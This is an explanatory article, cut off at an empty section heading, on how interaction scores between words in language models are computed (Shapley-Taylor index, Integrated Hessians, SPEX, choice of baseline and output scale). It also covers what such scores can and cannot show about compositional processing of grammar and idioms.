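# Entangled inputs in language models and whether they show compositional processing

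## What it means to process two inputs jointly

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word that might fill a given position, usually the next one. Two of its inputs interact, or are "entangled", when their joint effect on the output differs from the sum of their separate effects. Researchers measure interaction largely because it might reveal something about composition, which in linguistics means working out a phrase's meaning from the meanings of its words and the grammar that joins them.

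Researchers have taken high interaction scores between words as evidence both for and against compositional processing, sometimes in the same paper. Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, scored pairs of words in two older models, GPT-2 and BERT. In GPT-2, scores were higher for words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure, and the team took this as a sign that the model ties a modifier's meaning to the word it modifies. Both models also had higher scores inside idioms such as "break a leg", which the team took as a sign of "a less compositional treatment of the whole phrase".

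Earlier work on LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modelling before transformers, already included both expectations. In *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, Saphra and Lopez (2020) contrasted "slice of cake" with "piece of cake", the idiom for an easy task. They expected the words of the idiom to depend heavily on each other, since its meaning does not break down into theirs. But they also expected "cake" to depend more on "slice" than on "happily" in "happily eat a slice of cake", since "slice" is closer to it in the grammatical structure. They therefore predicted a high score both for idioms and for phrases built by grammar, so the score alone does not distinguish the two.

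### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts.

Attention moves information between positions in the text. At each position, the model compares the vector there with the vectors at other positions, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average of information from those positions. In an autoregressive model such as GPT-2, which predicts the next token, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In a masked model such as BERT, which fills in a hidden token, a position can draw on both sides. The feedforward layer (often called an "MLP") works on one position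 at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix.

Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its result to it:

x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors at other positions)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

The running total at a position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies this total by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results, so each token's probability depends on the other tokens' logits as well as its own.

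### Interaction as a difference between four runs

Let f be a number from the model's output, for instance the logit of one candidate word. To find the interaction of inputs A and B, a researcher runs the model four times: with both inputs, with A only, with B only and with neither. The effect of A by itself is f(A) − f(neither), and likewise for B. The joint effect is f(A,B) − f(neither). Taking the two separate effects away from the joint one leaves

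I(A,B) = f(A,B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither).

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) describes this quantity as the discrete counterpart of a second derivative. "Removing" an input means replacing it, for example with a vector of zeros or a token from outside the vocabulary. The result depends on the replacement, on whether f is a logit or a probability, and on which other words are present. The index averages over the different sets of other words that can be present.

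*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives a second way to read the same formula. If the terms are regrouped as [f(A,B) − f(B)] − [f(A) − f(neither)], I is the contribution of A when B is present minus the contribution of A when B is absent. Exchanging A and B gives the same number. A positive value therefore means that the presence of one input increases the other's marginal contribution, as Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) put it in *Faith-Shap*, and a negative value means that the contribution decreases. At zero, each input has the same effect whether or not the other is present.

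| A and B | f | neither | A only | B only | both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good", "funny" | positive sentiment | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| "Eiffel", "Paris" | logit of "France" | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| "not", "good" | positive sentiment | 0 | −0.5 | 2 | −1.5 | −3 |
| "not", "bad" | positive sentiment | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| "hot", "dog" | logit of "mustard" | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3 | 2.5 |

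Two inputs can each move the output a good deal and still have an interaction of zero, as "good" and "funny" do. The value can also be negative when the inputs agree. "Eiffel" and "Paris" point the same way, but the second clue adds little once the first is there. The sign doesn't identify the type of operation either, since negation gives a negative value with "good" and a positive one with "bad". Dhamdhere and colleagues treat negation as a case where interaction ought to appear, and hold that a sentiment model without that interaction needs fixing. When f is a vector of outputs, researchers commonly report the length of the difference, as Singhvi and colleagues do, and a length has no sign.

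### The principle of compositionality

Interaction is a matter of arithmetic, while composition is a matter of meaning, and the link between them is less direct than it looks. On the principle of compositionality, in the form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents together fix the meaning of the whole. Richard Montague gave the idea a mathematical form. Let F be a rule of grammar that joins expressions e₁ to eₖ into a larger one, and let m(e) be the meaning of e. The language is compositional if for every such F there is a function G with

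m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ)).

For example, one rule joins "Caesar" and "conquered Gaul" into a sentence. The meaning of "Caesar" can be the man, and the meaning of "conquered Gaul" can be the set of people who conquered Gaul. The function G then returns true if the man belongs to the set and false otherwise.

Nothing here requires G to be addition. The philosopher David Lewis was drawn to a single G for all cases, which applies a function to its argument. Paul Pietroski has argued for conjunction in that role. A toy case shows what follows for interaction. Suppose a system represents two parts by the numbers a and b and combines them by multiplying, and that removing a part puts a₀ or b₀ in its place. Then

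I = ab − ab₀ − a₀b + a₀b₀ = (a − a₀)(b − b₀),

which is nonzero whenever both parts differ from their replacements. Yet the system applies one rule to every pair, and it is as compositional as one could ask. With addition as the rule, I would be zero. Addition is compositional too, as Singhvi and colleagues point out in support of their reading of idioms, but it does not follow that whatever departs from addition departs from composition. Pure addition is in any case a poor way to build sentences. A plain sum of word vectors is the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", so it cannot record who did the biting.

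The principle of compositionality is also weaker than it sounds. In the encyclopedia entry *Compositionality*, Nefdt and Potts (2024) note a formal result that any assignment of meanings can be encoded compositionally if the meanings are abstract enough. They add that the principle does not settle what the parts are, so an analyst may treat "a lot of" as a single unit. One response is to require more than the existence of a function from parts to whole. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) makes compositionality a matter of degree. On its definition, a set of representations is compositional to the extent that it can express a lot but can still be described briefly as a simple function of symbolic parts. Researchers have not agreed on such refinements. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) attributes the large number of competing tests for neural networks to differences in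 what researchers mean by calling a model compositional.

### Behaviour, representation and processing

Some of that disagreement comes from confusing claims about three different things. Compositional behaviour means producing the outputs that a compositional procedure would produce, regardless of how they are computed. A compositional representation is an internal state, such as the vector for a phrase, that breaks down into contributions from the parts. Compositional processing means computing the result for a whole from reusable results for its parts, using an operation that also applies to other parts. Nefdt and Potts make nearly the same distinctions for human language, which they call outcome, state and process compositionality. For example, people may say "better late than never" from memory, even though a linguist can analyse it compositionally.

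An example from the philosopher Gareth Evans shows that the same behaviour can come from different processing. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) retell it in *From Frege to chatGPT*, their survey of the long dispute over whether neural networks can have composition at all. In the example, a language has ten names and ten predicates, which combine into one hundred sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and a rule for joining them, while another has learned a separate fact for each sentence. The two behave identically on those hundred sentences. To tell them apart, Evans proposed introducing a new name, z, in one sentence, Fz, and seeing whether the speaker then understands Gz and Hz.

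A model's internal representations can also hold information that its answers don't reliably reflect. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, tested twelve models from four families on inferences such as whether a red car is a vehicle, and on whether they can tell that a trenchcoat is a coat but a turncoat is not. They prompted the models for answers and separately looked for the relevant information in the models' hidden vectors, training a simple classifier on the vectors for two of the three tests. They found the information in the vectors at rates above chance throughout, but the models' answers were erratic. On one test, a Llama 2 model's score fell from 78 to 18 after further training to follow instructions.

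Part of this gap may be due to the prompting. On another test, five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33, the score a model gets by giving the same answer to every question on a balanced yes-or-no test. Researchers can infer little from such a score about how well a model understands adjectives. Still, the study shows that a researcher who looked only at the models' answers would have reached different conclusions from one who looked only at their vectors.

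To describe a model's processing, we need to know which route it takes to the answer. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) uses two-step questions of the form g(f(x)). Asked for the birth year of the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, a model might first identify John Boyne and then his birth year, 1971, or it might go directly from the title to 1971. On the first route, John Boyne is an intermediate result, a value computed from some of the input and then used to compute the answer.

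### Five claims about joint processing

"Processing two inputs jointly" can mean any of the following, listed from the weakest claim about the model's mechanism to the strongest.

1. Some internal state depends on both inputs, so that changing either one changes the state.
2. The output is not additive in the two inputs.
3. One input changes how the model uses the other, as when "not" redirects what later layers do with "good".
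4. The model computes an intermediate result from both inputs, such as a vector recording that a reviewer disliked the film.
5. The model uses that intermediate result, so that altering it would alter the answer to match.

A transformer's internal states easily come to depend on both inputs, because attention mixes information between positions from the first layer on. Some critics have nonetheless drawn strong conclusions from this dependence. Veres (2022), in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, cites a proof about what transformers can compute in which the word "I" must receive different vectors in "I am happy" and "I am Bob". Veres concludes that the contribution of the part depends on the whole, "a direct contradiction to compositionality". This follows only if the vector at the position of "I" represents the meaning of "I" and nothing else, but the residual stream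 there can carry the word's own contribution together with information about its neighbours. A state that was simply the sum of two word vectors would depend on both words and still be straightforwardly compositional.

An output can be non-additive even when neither input changes how the model uses the other. Suppose each of two words adds 3 to an internal total, and a last step reduces any total above 4 to 4. The output is 0 with neither word, 3 with either word alone, and 4 with both, so the interaction is 4 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −2. Before the last step, each word adds 3 whether or not the other is present.

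A model can compute an intermediate result without using it. Khandelwal and Pavlick caution that finding a value in the residual stream does not guarantee that the model relies on it, and Dhar and colleagues make the same caveat about their classifiers. Veres disagrees with Nefdt and Potts on a closely related question. Veres thinks that the structured states researchers find in language models do not drive the computation, while Nefdt and Potts think that the models do arrive at compositional processes in at least some cases.

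A stronger claim can be true of a model even when a weaker one is false. For example, a model might add two numbers by computing their total internally and then outputting it. If the inputs are 3 and 4, and zero replaces a missing number, the four runs give 0, 3, 4 and 7, so the interaction is zero. But the model has still computed an intermediate result from both inputs and used it. A model that shows no interaction may therefore still process its inputs jointly in the sense that matters most for composition.

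An interaction score directly measures whether two inputs combine additively. A nonzero score also guarantees that the output depends on both inputs, because the score would be zero if either input never affected f. It may be a reason to suspect that one word changes the use of another, subject to the kind of exception just given. But it gives no direct evidence about intermediate results or how they are used, as Evans's two speakers show. One model could compute its outputs from parts, while another looks them up in a table with an entry for every phrase, including phrases with a word removed. If their outputs match, their interaction scores match exactly, because the formula uses only those outputs.

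Both readings of a high score rely on information besides the score. The reading for modifiers relies on how close the words are in a parse of the sentence, and the reading for idioms relies on the phrase's meaning not following from its words. These are facts about English, not observations of how the model reached its output. Singhvi and colleagues list as a limitation that their evidence is correlational, and propose testing what interactions cause as a next step.

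## How interaction is measured and what the score depends on

The four-run difference compares two inputs, but a sentence has many words, and the result for any two of them can change with the others. Suppose a model scores the phrase "not very good" for positive sentiment, and a researcher records the output for every set of words left in place:

| Words present | f |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −0.5 |
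| very | 0 |
| good | 2 |
| not, very | −0.5 |
| not, good | −1.5 |
| very, good | 3 |
| not, very, good | −1 |

The interaction of "not" and "good" is −3 without "very", as before, and −1 + 0.5 − 3 + 0 = −3.5 with it. To give the pair a single score, we need a rule for averaging over such contexts. The usual rules come from game theory.

### Shapley values and the Shapley-Taylor index

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a game among players who cooperate. For a language model, the players are words and the proceeds are the output. Put the words in a random order and add them one at a time. Each word receives the change in output at the moment it enters, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders. For a set N of n words, with C(n−1, |T|) standing for the number of ways to choose |T| words from the other n−1,

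φ(i) = Σ [F(T ∪ i) − F(T)] / (n · C(n−1, |T|)), summed over all T ⊆ N that leave out i.

In the example, "good" comes first in two of the six orders and adds 2 each time. It adds −1 when only "not" precedes it, 3 when only "very" does, and −0.5 in each of the two orders where it comes last. The average, about 0.83, is its Shapley value. The values for "not" and "very" are −2.17 and 0.33, and the three add up to −1, the score of the whole phrase. The value for "good" is 0.83 rather than 2 because it includes part of the interaction with "not", but a reader can't tell this from the value alone.

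The Shapley-Taylor interaction index (STII) separates the two. Dhamdhere and colleagues again use a random order. A single word now receives only its effect when all other words are absent. A pair receives the four-run difference, computed with whichever words come before both members of the pair. Averaging over orders gives

STII(i, j) = (2/n) Σ δ(T) / C(n−1, |T|), summed over all T ⊆ N that leave out i and j,

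where δ(T) is the four-run difference for i and j with the words of T present in all four runs. With three words, the empty context has weight 2/3 and the context with the third word has weight 1/3. "Not" and "good" therefore score (2/3)(−3) + (1/3)(−3.5), or about −3.17. "Very" and "good" score 0.83, and "not" and "very" score −0.17. Together with the single-word effects of −0.5, 0 and 2, these again add up to −1.

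Two words can have a nonzero STII even if they would not interact on their own. For example, "not" and "very" do not interact when "good" is absent, but their score is −0.17. The full phrase scores 0.5 lower than predicted from its words and pairs, and the index divides this three-way remainder equally among the three pairs. In general, it divides a remainder among t words equally among all t(t−1)/2 pairs of those words.

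The weights also favour contexts with few words in them. In a ten-word sentence, the four-run difference with all eight other words removed has 20% of the weight, and the one with all eight in place has 2.2%. Contexts missing at least half of the other words together have 78%. So the score for a pair mostly reflects how the model handles fragments of the sentence.

Other indices weight the same differences differently. The older Shapley interaction index (SII) gives every context size the same total weight, and the Banzhaf interaction index gives every context the same weight. Tsai and colleagues note that, once pairs are included, the scores from either index don't always add up to the change in output. The choice of index can determine whether a pair appears to interact at all. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a majority function, which returns 1 when at least half of its inputs are present.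 With three inputs, the four-run difference for any pair is 1 when the third input is absent and −1 when it is present. The SII averages these to 0, while the STII is 1/3.

The same team applied the STII to a convolutional network (one that processes short windows of text) that rated film reviews. The negation in "won't be disappointed" accounted for 0.778 of the total change in output. But "A" and "crisp" scored 0.48 in a review beginning "A crisp psychological drama". The team attributed this to "crisp" coming at the start of the review, which has little to do with how the two words combine in meaning.

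### Second derivatives

For inputs that vary continuously, the mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j, corresponds to the four-run difference. It measures how the slope of f in one input changes as the other input changes. The Hessian matrix contains these derivatives for every pair of inputs. Words are discrete, but the vectors that represent them are continuous, so researchers can take derivatives with respect to those vectors. This method doesn't remove any inputs, so it needs no baseline.

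But a derivative describes only the immediate surroundings of one input. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) describes two ways this can cause second derivatives to miss interactions. The first involves ReLU, a function used in many networks that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network consists of flat pieces, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. (GPT-2 and BERT use a smooth alternative.) The second problem is saturation. Suppose a network has learned XOR, so its output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. The inputs interact strongly, but the output levels off around each of the four possible input combinations, so the second derivatives there are zero.

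Their remedy, Integrated Hessians, collects second derivatives along the straight path from a baseline x′ to the input x:

Γ(i, j) = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂x_i∂x_j dα dβ.

For ReLU networks, the method first replaces ReLU with a smooth approximation, which requires no retraining. It finds the negative interaction in XOR. It also finds different interactions in two sentiment models given the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer, rated the sentence positive with 98.2% confidence and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A convolutional network rated it negative with 97.6% confidence, and its main interactions were negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

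*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, describes Integrated Hessians as a continuous analogue of the STII, but the two can give quite different numbers. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) uses the example x₁ + x₁x₂² with a baseline of zero. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the function equals 10, of which 9 comes from the product. The STII assigns all 9 to the pair. Integrated Hessians assign 4 to the pair and the other 5 to the inputs separately, because they integrate along a path that varies both inputs together. The mixed second derivative at that point is 6.

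All these scores are symmetric, so they can't show whether "not" changes the use of "good" or the other way round. Baniecki and colleagues propose directional scores, which measure how much one input changes the credit that another receives. For the same function, their version based on Shapley values divides the 9 equally between the two directions, while the version based on integrated gradients divides it 3 to 6. The direction therefore depends on the method of assigning credit as well as on the function.

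### The cost of exact scores

An exact Shapley value or STII requires the model's output for every subset of the words. For n words, that takes 2ⁿ runs, which is 16,384 for 14 words, about a million for 20, and about 10³⁰ for 100. Researchers can instead average over a random sample of the orders in which words are added, but this is also slow. Janizek and colleagues estimated that approximate SII scores for a thousand examples with 500 inputs each would take 1,000 hours, even on a five-layer network.

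Recent methods for large models start from the observation that a small number of interactions account for most of the variation in the output. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, write the output for a mask m as a sum over groups of words k:

f(m) = Σ (−1)^⟨m,k⟩ F(k),

where ⟨m,k⟩ counts the words that the mask and the group have in common. This is a Fourier transform, and each coefficient F(k) measures the importance of one group. For a pair, the coefficient is a quarter of the plain average of the four-run difference over all contexts.

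It is hard to find the few large coefficients without trying every group. The team runs the model on a planned set of masks, which yields sums of many coefficients. Since few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain only one large coefficient. Shifting the masks in a known pattern flips that coefficient's sign in some runs, and the pattern of flips identifies the words in the group. The masks follow an error-correcting code, a method for recovering messages from noisy signals.

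SPEX handles about 1,000 inputs, while earlier methods managed about 20. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words one at a time give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", whereas SPEX identifies the pair. But SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for a text with 100 inputs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut that number by a factor of about ten in *ProxySPEX*. They found that large interactions among several inputs usually come with large interactions among subsets of those inputs. Decision trees easily learn functions with this structure, so they fit an ensemble of trees to the model's outputs on masked text and extract the interactions from the trees.

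They measured this hierarchy on only 20 examples from each of two tasks, sentiment analysis and image captioning, with fairly small models. For each of the strongest interactions, they measured what share of the groups formed by leaving out one input were also among the strongest. The average share was consistently above 80%. An XOR-like interaction, in which the pair matters but neither input does on average, would not fit this pattern.

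Interactions extracted from a tree describe the tree, which may differ from the model. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, correct for the difference. If F̂ is the tree's approximation of F, then

interaction in F = interaction in F̂ + interaction in (F − F̂).

They compute the first term exactly and estimate the second from the same masked runs. Across 54 datasets, their method had lower error than ProxySPEX and the other leading method, often by orders of magnitude. The correction does not always help, because its random error grows with the number of inputs, and grows faster for larger groups. The team recommends it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, unless the number of runs is very large. For long prompts, an uncorrected score from the trees is therefore usually more practical.

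Kang et al. and Butler et al. both judge an approximation by how well it predicts the model's output on randomly masked text, in which about half the inputs are missing. A good result means that the approximation matches the model on masked text, which may be a poor guide to how the model processes whole sentences.

### The output scale

Even an exact score depends on which number the researcher takes from the model. Let the logit of some answer be −4 + 2A + 2B, where A and B are 1 if an input is present and 0 if it is absent. Let the only alternative answer have a logit of 0. The softmax then gives these results:

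| | neither | A only | B only | both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Log-probability | −4.02 | −2.13 | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.46 |

The same four runs show no interaction when the score is the logit, a positive interaction when it is the probability, and a negative interaction when it is the log probability. The logit is additive by construction. The softmax curve is steeper near 0.5 than near 0, so adding the second input raises the probability more than adding the first. The log probability flattens as the probability approaches 1, so adding the second input raises it less than adding the first.

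Statisticians know that whether inputs interact can depend on the scale used for the output. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines the absence of interaction separately for differences in probability, log-probability and log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which equals the logit in this example). *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows that in a logistic regression, an input's Shapley value depends on the other inputs if the output is a probability, but not if it is in log-odds.

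Some interactions remain under any increasing transformation of the output. If an input raises the output in one context and lowers it in another, no such transformation can make the inputs additive, because it preserves the order of the values. In the example at the start of this section, "good" raises the score from 0 to 2 on its own but lowers it from −0.5 to −1.5 after "not". In the earlier example of "hot", "dog" and the logit of "mustard", adding either word always raises the logit, so some increasing transformation would remove the interaction entirely. A reversal is therefore better evidence than a large score that two words are deeply entangled.

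Logits have an advantage over probabilities for studying a model's mechanism, because the softmax is the same fixed formula in every model and the interaction it adds is not evidence of how a particular model combines words. But adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit can show an interaction that makes no difference to the model's predictions. Taking the difference between two logits removes any such shift. The shift is still included in the length of the whole vector of logit interactions, which Singhvi and colleagues report after dividing by the length of the original output.

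### Products and separation rank

Conversely, a function can have an interaction on its raw scale and be additive after a logarithm. Suppose one word triples the probability of a given next word and another quadruples it, starting from 0.01. The probability is 0.01 with neither word, 0.03 with the first, 0.04 with the second and 0.12 with both, so the interaction is 0.12 − 0.03 − 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.06. On the log scale, the interaction is zero. It is also zero on that scale for any product g(A)h(B) of positive functions, since log[g(A)h(B)] = log g(A) + log h(B).

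Some researchers treat a product as the case in which two inputs are independent. Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020), in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, use a measure called separation rank. Divide the inputs into two groups, A and B. The separation rank of a function f is the smallest number R for which

f(A, B) = g₁(A)h₁(B) + … + g_R(A)h_R(B).

A single product has separation rank 1, and the team calls such a function separable because, in probability theory, two variables are independent when their joint density is a product. A sum g(A) + h(B) generally has rank 2, because writing it takes two products, g(A)·1 and 1·h(B). The two measures therefore rank these functions in opposite orders, because the sum has zero interaction but the higher separation rank.

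Levine and colleagues proved how separation rank grows in a simplified transformer without softmax, ReLU or normalisation. With few layers, it grows double-exponentially with depth. Once the number of layers passes the base-3 logarithm of the width (the length of the vectors), separation rank grows exponentially with depth and width together. For a width of 768, this change comes after about six layers. The results hold for almost every setting of the weights, so they describe what the architecture can typically do, whether or not training has taught it any grammar. They tested the predictions on ordinary transformers with 6 to 48 layers by comparing how well the models predicted text, but did not measure separation rank itself.

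Separation rank describes a function over all the values its inputs could take, while the STII describes one text compared with a baseline. So a model with a very high separation rank could still have little interaction between two particular words.

### What stands in for a removed word

The system described earlier that multiplies a by b has an interaction of (a − a₀)(b − b₀), where a₀ and b₀ are the replacements. For a = 3 and b = 4, replacing both numbers with 0 gives an interaction of 12. Replacing both with 2 gives 2, and replacing a with 5 and b with 2 gives −4. Only the replacements differ between the three cases; the system and its inputs are the same.

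Replacing a word with a vector of zeros, a padding token or a mask token can produce input unlike anything the model saw in training, and the model may behave erratically on it. The alternative is to sample replacement words and average the results. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) distinguishes interventional baselines, which sample replacements without regard to the remaining words, from observational baselines, which sample replacements that fit them.

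Replacements that fit the context keep the text natural, but they can restore what the researcher meant to remove. In "kick the ___", a sampler that picks likely words may well supply "bucket" again, so the removal has no effect. This would tend to lower the scores of fixed phrases in particular. Some researchers also object to these observational baselines on causal grounds, because removing a word should break its connection with the others.

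### Testing the scores against known rules

Since no baseline is obviously right, Jumelet and Zuidema tested which ones work. They trained small networks to tell well-formed strings from corrupted ones in artificial languages whose rules they wrote. Each network reached 100% accuracy on its training and test strings, so they inferred that it had learned the rule. They then checked whether the interaction scores pointed to the symbols that the rule connects. They report results for single-layer LSTMs and observed similar results for transformers.

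Their measure is the average relative rank. For a symbol i whose partner under the rule is j, they rank i's interactions with all the other symbols from weakest to strongest and find where j falls. A value of 1 means the partner always has the strongest interaction, and random scores give about 0.5.

In the first language, a string is well-formed if its first two symbols are identical. The STII scored 0.83 with a zero baseline and 1.00 with replacements taken from other strings, whether well-formed or corrupted. Integrated Hessians scored 1.00 with well-formed strings as the baseline but 0.31, worse than chance, with corrupted ones.

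The second language consists of correctly nested round and square brackets, up to 20 symbols long. Its rule connects each opening bracket with the one that closes it. The most successful baseline replaced each bracket with its counterpart of the other type, so "(" became "[".

| Method | Brackets: zero | Brackets: other type | Brackets: sampled to fit | RoBERTa: zero | RoBERTa: padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
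| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.956 | 0.702 | 0.757 |
| SII | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.746 | 0.668 |
| STII | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.741 | 0.708 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | – | 0.577 | 0.516 |

On networks that had mastered the task, the STII did little better than chance with a zero baseline but was almost perfect with the other bracket type as the baseline. The second baseline works because changing the type of one bracket breaks a well-formed string, while changing both members of a matching pair leaves it well-formed. Let f be 1 for a well-formed string and 0 otherwise. With the rest of the string intact, the four-run difference for a matching pair is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. For any other two brackets, changing both still breaks the string, so the difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

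This baseline works because its designers knew the rule. Jumelet and Zuidema acknowledge that it depends on the task and that they do not see how to apply it to natural language. Replacements sampled to fit the remaining brackets did nearly as well, at 0.991, without being tailored to the task. But the language was small enough for the researchers to generate all its strings up to a certain length and sample from those, which nobody can do for English.

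They then tested a version of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, that was trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They used sentences of at most 14 words so that they could compute the STII exactly, and a parser to find each word's "parent", the word on which it depends grammatically. A method did well if a word had its strongest interaction with its parent. The zero baseline, which had failed on brackets, now gave some of the best results, including 0.741 for the STII, so success on the artificial languages had not predicted success on English.

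The scores for English are well above chance, but there is reason to be careful with them. Agreement with grammar correlated only weakly (0.14) with the model's predictions of acceptability. Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that the structure they extracted only partly drives the model's comprehension. They leave open whether the methods failed to transfer to English or the model relied less on grammatical dependencies than expected.

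The other reason is that the best score on English, 0.757, came from group ablation, which measures the drop in output when both words are removed, without subtracting their separate effects. The drop is large whenever one of the words matters a lot, even if the two do not interact. A word's parent is often the main verb or noun of its phrase, and removing it would damage the sentence anyway. Some of the apparent agreement between interaction and grammar may therefore reflect the importance of individual words.

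For the artificial languages, perfect accuracy on well-formed and slightly corrupted strings doesn't show how a network handles vectors of zeros, which were absent from its training data. A low score with a zero baseline may therefore accurately reflect erratic behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, rather than a failure of the measure to detect the rule.

Later tests have separated some of these possibilities, though mostly outside language. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) runs each method twice on synthetic data with known interactions. The first run uses the true function that generated the data, so any error comes from the method. The second uses a model fitted to noisy samples, which may have missed real interactions or learned spurious ones. Jumelet and Zuidema trained to perfect accuracy to close this gap between the model and the true function, but that isn't possible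 for ordinary English text.

Baniecki and colleagues give an example from a small transformer trained to add integers. Integrated Hessians assigned a separate effect to the minus sign before a 5, although a minus sign contributes nothing until a number follows it. This is the same leakage from pairs to single inputs as in their formula.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tested whether interaction scores stay the same when only the template around a question changes, for instance from "Answers" to "ANSWERS". They gave language models multiple-choice questions and measured interactions on the log-odds of the correct answer. Even when a model's answer stayed the same, 60–80% of its strongest interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. In one case, the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" went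 from 0.62 to 0.61, while that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06.

Added together, the interactions of all groups of words reproduce the model's output exactly on every masked version of a text. This is true of any function, including a table of memorised answers, because there are as many interactions as masked versions. It is nevertheless part of the reason Qin and colleagues regard interactions as the "inference patterns" that a model uses. Their finding that a few percent of the interactions are nearly enough to reproduce the output is more informative about the models. The instability was greatest for interactions among many words, so scores for pairs are probably more stable than the overall figures suggest.

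## Experiments relating interaction to grammar and idioms

Most of the direct evidence on whether interaction between words follows the grammar of a sentence comes from two studies. In 2020, Saphra and Lopez studied a small LSTM. In 2025, Singhvi and colleagues, including Saphra, extended the work to GPT-2 and BERT and also studied idioms and speech.

### Interdependence in an LSTM

An LSTM processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a vector, the hidden state, that summarises the words so far. At each word it computes gates, numbers that control how much old information to keep and how much new information to add. It computes each gate by applying a nonlinear function to a sum of contributions from the current word and the previous hidden state. Words interact through these nonlinear functions and through the multiplications that follow them.

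Saphra and Lopez used an existing method, contextual decomposition, which doesn't remove any words. It splits the hidden state into a part due to a chosen set of words and a part due to everything else, including interactions between the chosen words and the rest. The method divides the output of each nonlinear function among its inputs in the manner of a Shapley value, averaging what each input adds over the possible orders of adding them. For example, tanh gives 0.76 for an input of 1 and 0.96 for an input of 2. If two words each contribute 1 to the input, the first one counted adds 0.76 and the second adds 0.20, so each receives the average, 0.48.

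Let h(A) be the part of the hidden state due to the words in A. The decompositional interdependence of A and B is

DI(A, B) = ‖h(A∪B) − h(A) − h(B)‖ / ‖h(A∪B)‖,

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. If h(A) is (3, 0), h(B) is (0, 4) and h(A∪B) is (3, 4), the interdependence is zero. If h(A∪B) is (6, 8) instead, the leftover vector is (3, 4), and the interdependence is 5/10, or 0.5. The measure has the same aim as the STII but applies to an internal state rather than an output, and it needs no baseline.

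The interaction measure depends heavily on the decomposition, however. The two parts added up to the model's real logits with an average error below one part in 100,000, but the split between them can still be wrong. Changing words outside the chosen set can alter the part that the method credits to the words inside it. Saphra and Lopez call this error crucial because their measure consists of the interactions left over after the split.

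The researchers trained a one-layer LSTM with a 400-number hidden state on Wikipedia text and measured interdependence between words in English sentences annotated with dependency trees. In the tree for "Socrates asked the student trick questions", "trick" is one link from "questions", two from "asked" and four from "the". Words close together in a sentence had higher interdependence regardless of their grammatical relation, and such words also tend to be close in the tree. The researchers therefore compared each pair only with other pairs the same number of words apart. They also separated open classes of words, such as nouns and adjectives, from closed classes, such as determiners and prepositions, which are easier to predict from context.

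Within these groups, interdependence broadly fell as syntactic distance rose. The pattern was clearer for words further apart in the sentence, perhaps because neighbouring words influence each other in ways largely unrelated to syntax. Saphra and Lopez plotted averages rather than reporting a correlation, so it is hard to say how much of the variation syntax explained. They caution that some effects may come from the predictable way English sentences branch to the right. They left idioms to future work and did not test their prediction about "piece of cake".

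### The "either/or" experiments

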